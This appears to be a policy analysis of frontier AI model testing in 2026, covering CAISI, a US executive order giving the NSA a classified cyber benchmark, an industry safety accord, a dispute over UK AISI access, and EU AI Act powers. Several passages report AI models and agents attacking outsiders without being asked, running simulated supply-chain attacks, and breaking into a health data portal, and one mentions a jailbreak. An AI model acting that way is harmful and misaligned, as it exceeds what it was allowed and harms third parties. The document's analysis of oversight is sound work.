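NIST offers the centre some advantages. It is known for careful measurement, and companies can show it unfinished models because it doesn't punish them. As a civilian agency, it can also share methods with researchers who have no security clearance. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher moving to the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake along the way. Working out how to examine and score every step is a measurement problem that suits NIST.

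Private evaluators could do some of this, and developers increasingly hire them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role remains for government testing if private evaluators do this work. The government's main advantage is still its access to secret information. Government testing is not yet much harder for a company to end than private testing, because the company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement with CAISI just as it can dismiss an evaluator it has hired.

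NIST's main disadvantages are that it has little money to spare and that nobody has to act on its findings. The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with caution about a profitable product. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, or to the departments of State or War. A security department might protect CAISI's budget better, but it would probably publish less, and developers might be more reluctant to hand over models if they thought the same department could restrict them.

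NIST still seems the best place for the technical work, as long as CAISI can publish. If it cannot, the centre loses much of the benefit of being in a civilian standards agency and still has the small budget and weak legal position that come with it.

Two proposals in Congress would establish CAISI in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would make its present functions permanent and raise its funding to $20 million, a figure the House Committee on Appropriations had set as a ceiling. The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that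 audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

By July the sponsors had not formally introduced the larger bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Most Democrats objected to the breadth of its provision overriding state AI laws. Obernolte has also called for making CAISI a permanent unit within NIST, which is closer to the smaller bill. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

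The smaller bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But the bill, as Transformer describes it, would not change what the centre does, and it would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. A president could still force out a director or stop a report unless the law said otherwise. Two short additions would help a good deal: a fixed term for the director, and a duty to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within a set period after the model's release. Neither would give the centre power over developers, so companies would have little reason to stop cooperating.

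## The American executive order of June 2026: classified tests and a 30-day window

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second American route for testing unreleased models, separate from CAISI's agreements with developers. This route deals only with hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, has the main role. The order is public, but officials have not published the framework they wrote to carry it out.

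### What section 3 provides

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score, list of tests or amount of computing power from which a developer could work out the threshold. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, designating individual models or both. The Federation of American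 Scientists, a research and policy group, reads it as both, which seems right because the order gives nobody else the job of designating models.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. The partners get covered models early so that they can secure critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. An earlier section tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the order treats these models as useful to defenders as well as dangerous.

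### The window ends before public release

Under the order, the 30-day window ends when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this correctly, but many reports describe the window as ending at public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* uses similar wording.

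A model's release to selected partners and its public release can be months apart. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations. On the day Trump signed the order, the model was still not public, and the company was adding another 150 organisations to the group, according to Fortune (2026). If the order had applied to Mythos, the government's 30 days would have ended before the first partner received it.

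Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that allowed only three days of testing would still comply with the order's text. The order does not address developers that skip the partners and launch directly to the public. Their public launch would presumably end the window, but only the unpublished framework could settle that.

### The clause against licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so an agency can't cite the section to forbid a launch or make a developer wait for approval. President Biden's 2023 order was more forceful. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel companies to share safety test results for models above a certain capability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels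 Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. It doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls, or stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Under section 5, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer that felt officials were pressing it to take part could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

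### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a developer plans to give a nearly finished model, Cedar, to a group of banks on 15 April and to sell it to the public from 1 June.

| Date | Step | May the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | The developer asks whether Cedar is covered | Yes |
| Early March | The NSA runs its classified benchmark | Only by withholding the model |
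| Mid-March | The NSA's director designates Cedar a covered frontier model | No |
| From 16 March | The government gets access for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Before 15 April | The developer and officials choose the trusted partners | Yes |
| 15 April | The banks receive Cedar | The developer decides |
| 1 June | The public can buy Cedar | The developer decides |

The developer can stay out of the process by not asking and not sharing. But once Cedar is on sale, the NSA could test it as any customer could, and designate it then. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label, according to Breaking Defense.

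The developer may not learn why Cedar crossed the threshold, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The developer can negotiate over access, since the order provides for protection of trade secrets and limits on how officials use the model. It can also refuse a partner that officials suggest, or choose all its partners itself.

If the NSA finds on 10 April that Cedar can break into almost anything, the order does not stop the developer from going ahead five days later. Officials can warn the developer and ask it to wait. They can also begin fixing the weaknesses Cedar found through a clearinghouse, which the order told the Treasury to set up with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches. Starting those fixes is probably the most useful thing the government can do with an early warning, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the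 Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called it off hours before the ceremony, saying, "I really thought that could've been a blocker." Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, linked the push for vetting to worries among banks and other institutions about how good AI had become at finding flaws in software. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, reported that one draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before launch, while some companies preferred about 14.

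Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had called Trump since the previous evening, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks had earlier indicated that he could accept the draft, but then began to worry that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that a later administration might abuse it. The draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, so section 3(c) was not a concession resulting from the cancellation.

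Officials were apparently working on a new version within days, because the government has since listed a seven-page draft dated 24 May among its records. Trump signed the final order on 2 June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks. Journalists described the 90 days as running to public release, while the 30 days run only to the release to trusted partners. A company that gave its partners a model 60 days before the public could give the government access 90 days before public release under either version. Still, 30 days of government testing fit more easily into the weeks a company spends on its own final checks, so Sacks was right that the new text is less likely to delay a launch.

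### A finished framework that few people have read

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. Shortly before a briefing on 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Officials were supposed to design the framework with the developers, and may have discussed earlier versions with some of them. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

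On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. Two days earlier, news had broken of a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish it. Developers did not have to disclose their results or even that they had taken part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source companies had generally not been invited to discuss the framework. These companies have to decide whether to join a process whose rules their largest competitors have seen.

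The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit has produced a little more information. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the executive branch is now choosing, without any legal basis, which companies may release products and which customers may use them. That overstates what the order allows, and a government doesn't need a special law to test a model that a company hands over willingly. But outsiders can't check whether the framework goes further than the order.

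On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, summarises the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which the government is withholding partly on national security grounds. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it had derived the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes.

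The index does not name the companies, but it shows that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. It also suggests that partners come largely from the developers' existing customers. Choosing partners this way is quick and practical, but a hospital or utility that doesn't already buy from a frontier developer could easily be left out, although the order mentions such organisations as needing help.

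### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Classifying the benchmark keeps its questions out of training data and its results away from criminals. Semafor's columnist thinks the reviews are really meant to give the American government a head start on new abilities, including ones it could use for its own hacking, and that the government would also want secrecy to protect this advantage.

These are good reasons to classify the tasks and some of the results, but weak reasons to hide the rules for taking part or who qualifies as a trusted partner. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold specific dangerous details and publish the rest. Otherwise, it warns, people may suspect that officials approved one company's model or held back a rival's because of political connections. According to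 TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson replied that the administration didn't have to share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can find errors in AISI's tests because AISI publishes reports on them. The NSA's benchmark probably has faults too, since almost every benchmark does, but only people with security clearances will be able to find them. The threshold doesn't have to be secret, since the European Union publishes its criteria for deciding which models face its strictest rules.

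### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The main criticism in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert can catch the error. The NSA may also have mixed motives, because it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at doing so.

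The case for the arrangement is that few organisations know as much about advanced hacking as the NSA, and that splitting the work would take up time in a window of at most 30 days. The director must also consult other officials, but they all work for the same president, and the director only has to hear their views.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation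 does.

Both proposals are sensible, and the second would be easy to adopt. The first would give the NSA a competent critic but not a fully independent one, because the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, would appoint the assessors. Letting CISA or Congress choose them would make them more independent. The assessors could also review the benchmark once or twice a year instead of checking every model, so their work wouldn't use up the 30 days.

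### Only hacking ability counts

A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking. The benchmark measures ability, so it may also miss a model that tends to attack outsiders without being asked, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's tests in July. CAISI's tests of biological and chemical risks fill part of this gap.

A narrow order was easier to agree on. Officials had just seen what Mythos could do to computer networks, and the Treasury, the NSA and CISA already knew how to work with banks and utilities on cyberattacks. But the order has no procedure for adding other dangers later.

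Even for hacking, the vetting may cover only some models. According to Semafor, people familiar with the plans told Politico that it would apply only to American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not make their code public. If that is right, the framework excludes open-weight models, though their hacking abilities are getting closer to the frontier. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that foreign companies may face objections from their own governments if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency, which gives them a reason not to take part.

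### How voluntary the process is

Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins, and a company that stays out may look careless to customers and investors. The firm compares the order with California's certification scheme for companies selling AI to the state, since rules for one buyer can quickly shape a whole market.

Federal purchasing could have a similar effect. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff and to ensure that these models are reliable and controllable. The Congressional Research Service treats this instruction and the order as related. A purchasing officer who must show that a model is reliable would find it convenient to ask whether the NSA has tested it. There is no public evidence that any agency requires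 such testing before buying a model, but a developer that wants government contracts has to consider the possibility.

The administration has also shown that it can restrict a model without using the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. A company that knows about these episodes may reasonably expect trouble if it refuses a request.

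The process is voluntary in law but probably less so in practice, at least for the largest developers. This helps the testers, because few important models are likely to go untested. It also puts some of the burdens of regulation on companies without giving them published rules or a right of appeal. Companies have reasons to hesitate before taking part. The Congressional Research Service notes that testers may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that collecting such details in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

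### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord relies on the companies to check themselves, with outside help. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as intended), including whether the models unexpectedly break into systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members will receive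 the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, is supposed to follow this up. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. Jay Clayton, who chairs the force, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary,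 is building a system through which companies will report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own members. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes an earlier draft order that would have called for one.

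On 3 December members of the force met the signatories and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

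The dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor that arrives early can help write good standards, though it would then be judging controls it had helped design.

### Private audit compared with state testing

The NSA measures what a model can do to a computer network, while an auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company with low standards could therefore pass its audit with a very dangerous model. The risk is greater because the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

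Private auditors do have some advantages. They can work inside a company throughout training and after release, whereas the executive order gives the government a single window of up to 30 days. Unlike the NSA's benchmark, the accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that act outside their instructions.

The main weakness of a private audit is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the contract for reporting too many problems. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board, with no mention of the government or the public. State testers don't depend on the developer's fees, and even OpenAI accepts, in its proposal for federal rules, that no company can replicate the government's access to secret information.

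Private audits and government testing could work well together if the government set the minimum standards and received the auditors' reports, while its own testers concentrated on dangers that can only be tested for with secret knowledge. As of early December 2026, the companies write the standards and the NSA keeps its threshold secret, so an auditor might approve a company's controls without knowing what the government had found in the model.

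## Who tests first: the American request to withhold models from Britain

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so the companies could comply without breaking British law. Less than three weeks later, Britain announced that it had regained access.

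### The first missing model

In June the American government had already imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. AISI had tested both models by then. In a Lords debate on 16 June, published by Westminster Brief, a minister said AISI was one of "only a handful" of organisations with access before release. A peer replied that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

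On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported on 9 September that AISI had not received it. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, while others suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the American government to give more partners access, including some abroad.

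The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, made the same point in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that AISI lacked Mythos 5.1 but said it could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This implies that missing a lesser update matters less. Mythos 5.1 is hard to class as a lesser update, because Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects AISI most wants to test.

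### The request

Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy and doesn't test models itself. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that the White House had the same policy for every new frontier model.

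It's hard to tell how new the policy was. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI had also submitted that model to the American government, so American agencies may have finished first. The June executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to "other trusted partners". If officials counted AISI as one of those partners, the request merely applied that sequence to Britain. But the order is voluntary, and nobody has published a time limit for the reviews mentioned in the request.

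The timing was awkward for Britain because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had met Trump in New York on 22 September and used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models covered by the request. They were public by the time the story appeared, so AISI could have tested them as any customer could. But it would have missed the chance to warn anyone before launch, and perhaps to test versions with the safeguards off.

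The British government avoided criticising Washington. It said in a statement that AISI continued to work closely with the American government, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

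### Confirmed facts and unnamed sources

Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Having sources in both governments makes the report more credible, but some parts of it are much better supported than others.

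| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch | De Zoete acknowledged this in his letter |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Unnamed American sources and an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference from the timing and from Anthropic's statement |
| OpenAI withheld a model | No model identified in the reports |
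| AISI regained access | Narayan, the AI minister, said so publicly |

The sources described a request, and no report identifies a legal order behind it, though several later headlines called it a "ban". Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is publicly known to have missed.

### The reversal and the 17 days

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request after lobbying by Narayan. He confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that in his speech he credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought together ministers and technology executives. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The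 named, public confirmation therefore came from the British side, which had an interest in announcing a success.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days. They probably counted from Politico's report on 24 September to the Telegraph's on 11 October, which are exactly 17 days apart. The date of the request itself is not public. The interruption lasted 41 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. Access to OpenAI's models may not have been interrupted.

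Lobbying may have helped bring about the reversal, but American policy was also changing. Trump had signed the accord with AI companies on 29 September, and his new task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American position on international safety work. We can't tell from one episode which of these factors mattered most, or whether Britain would win the same argument again. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

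### AISI's access since October

Narayan said on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* adds that Google had planned to restrict Gemini to vetted cybersecurity experts. The access was valuable, but Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so tests of a Google model are little evidence of whether those two companies had resumed sharing.

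The evidence is much better for OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and OpenAI has said that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the cyber safeguards were off. AISI therefore had more access than a customer within about five weeks of the reversal. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has said whether American agencies tested the model first, or how long AISI had before the launch.

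AISI published new experiments on Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 23 October, but it had obtained that model before the dispute. It is unclear from the reports of the reversal whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Britain's bargaining position

Britain has few leading developers but is unusually good at testing other countries' models. It offers the companies skilled attacks on their safeguards and a credible outside opinion. The American government benefits from a testing staff that Britain pays for and that is larger than the one at its own civilian centre. AISI can also share what it learns with its partners. It announced closer work with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

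Britain also has some diplomatic influence. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) says that AI will be a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham wants to be an "honest broker" between countries and to agree a single set of global principles. But Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". The work that makes Britain useful to other countries could therefore annoy the American government, whose consent Britain needs.

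Britain's threats are weaker than its offers. Parliament could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but if companies launched there late as a result, much of the harm would fall on British customers. Britain could stop sharing its findings with American agencies, but it would risk losing American information. Its most realistic threat is probably to name a company that has withheld a model, which would embarrass companies that publicly welcome outside testing.

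A request from a developer's own government outweighs its promise to AISI. Anthropic loses some goodwill if it disappoints AISI, but it risks another export restriction at short notice if it refuses the White House. In September it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The June restriction gave the later request much of its force, though no report describes an explicit threat. OpenAI would have had that restriction in mind too.

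RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, describes these events as part of a wider change in which officials call models "capabilities" and treat their release as something to control. A government that sees models this way will treat foreign testing as a security decision and feel less need to explain it in public. AISI also benefits from this view, because its ties to the security services help justify its access.

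In August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey advised Britain to negotiate guarantees of access between governments. This approach makes sense because the promise would come from the government that can block a model. However, a 2024 agreement between the two national institutes to test models together did not prevent the September request. A useful guarantee would have to specify how many days each side gets and what happens if an American review runs late. Washington could still break the guarantee, but it would have to do so openly.

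They also recommend running frontier models on British machines as protection against a "foreign kill switch". That would help keep existing services working in a dispute, but it wouldn't give AISI the next unreleased model.

### The case for one country going first

The American official gave the best argument for the American request. A model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in government networks, and the government wants to fix them before more people can find them. It makes sense for American agencies to start early because the main developers are American and the agencies can work with them under classified conditions. Britain would probably want the same head start if the leading developers were British.

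Secrecy is easier to keep with fewer testers. Each additional institute adds staff who know about an unreleased product, some of whom have access to it without its safeguards. AISI's accident in July, when its test agents attacked outsiders, gives Washington another reason for caution. But American developers had similar accidents, so AISI's accident supports stricter conditions for all testers more than it supports an American monopoly on testing.

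People also worry about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. Much testing can be done over a connection to the developer's computers, without moving the weights, so this objection is weaker than it would be if every institute needed its own copy. Login details could still be stolen, but the developer can cancel them.

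A single queue is also simpler for the developer. Its engineers can help one team at a time, fix the faults that team finds, and give the next team a better version, so the next team may waste less time on broken tools.

### The case for testing in parallel

Two testers may catch what one misses. Say each has a 30% chance of missing a particular dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. In practice AISI and the American testers share some methods and software, so their errors are likely to overlap. If each misses the flaw with probability *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

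*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, that comes to 19.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a second test can help a good deal even when the testers resemble each other.

This argument for having two tests applies equally if they run one after the other, provided that both finish before release. But the second tester then depends on the first to finish on time. If American agencies took 30 days and AISI then took three weeks, testing would last 51 days, compared with 30 if both tested in parallel. A company with a launch date and a commercial rival would be tempted to save time by shortening the second test, so a rule about who goes first could easily leave AISI with nothing to test before release.

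The American order covers hacking ability, while AISI also tests behaviour and safeguards. During the dispute, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated outsiders without being asked (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A benchmark of hacking ability might not have revealed that tendency. AISI had tested the model before its release, and the public could lose such findings if AISI no longer had early access to models.

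Other countries need warning too. After AISI's Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. AISI published that result two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so early access did not produce an early public warning, but it did give officials a chance to prepare. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the prime minister saw the findings before publication.

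Australia's experience suggests that even pre-release testing may come too late. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Changing the order in which governments test finished models would not prevent an accident during a company's own training or testing. The countries at risk would need developers to report such accidents promptly.

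The case for parallel testing is stronger than the case for an American head start when the ally is close and has a capable institute. American agencies could still hear first about any flaw in American systems, and AISI could delay publication until the flaw was fixed. This would protect the networks the White House said it was worried about without keeping the whole model from Britain. If Washington insists on a head start, the period should be short and set in advance, and the developer should agree not to launch until AISI has had its promised time. The case for parallel testing gets weaker as the number of institutes grows, because each one adds to the developer's work and the risk of a leak, while probably finding fewer new problems. Most countries would do better to receive the findings than to repeat every test.

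## The European Union: testing backed by law

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over AI developers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can demand information about a model and access to test it, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office, which also represents the EU in the international network of institutes, has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information, and European testers had received the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI later than AISI did.

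### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act applies to general-purpose models, which must have "significant generality" under the definition the European Commission quotes. Stricter rules apply to those "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do widespread harm to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights in the EU.

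Because a model's ability is hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token of training text. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

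6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This agrees with Meta's own estimate and is almost four times the threshold.

A developer can do this calculation before training ends, but it can't do the same for the American threshold, which is classified. Computing power is a crude measure, though. It doesn't show whether a model is good at hacking, and developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and letting a developer argue that a model above it doesn't.

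### From the developer's own tests to a fine

The developer must act first, by notifying the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice may come months before release. Under Article 55, the developer must also test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the developer must do this testing before putting the model on the EU market.

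The AI Office can check the developer's work by requesting documents and other information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must give reasons and a deadline, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*.

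An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The law firm CMS reported that the draft allowed the Commission to require access through programming interfaces and to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. This is potentially much deeper access than AISI usually gets.

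If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it (Article 93). Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving false information or refusing access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% figure in some news reports applies to prohibited uses of AI. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must let the company see the file and respond to its preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

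### What can happen before release

| Step | Who acts | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Yes |
| Testing and reducing risks | Developer | Yes, and it continues afterwards |
| Request for information about the model | AI Office | Disputed |
| Evaluation with access to the model | AI Office or appointed experts | Disputed |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | No |
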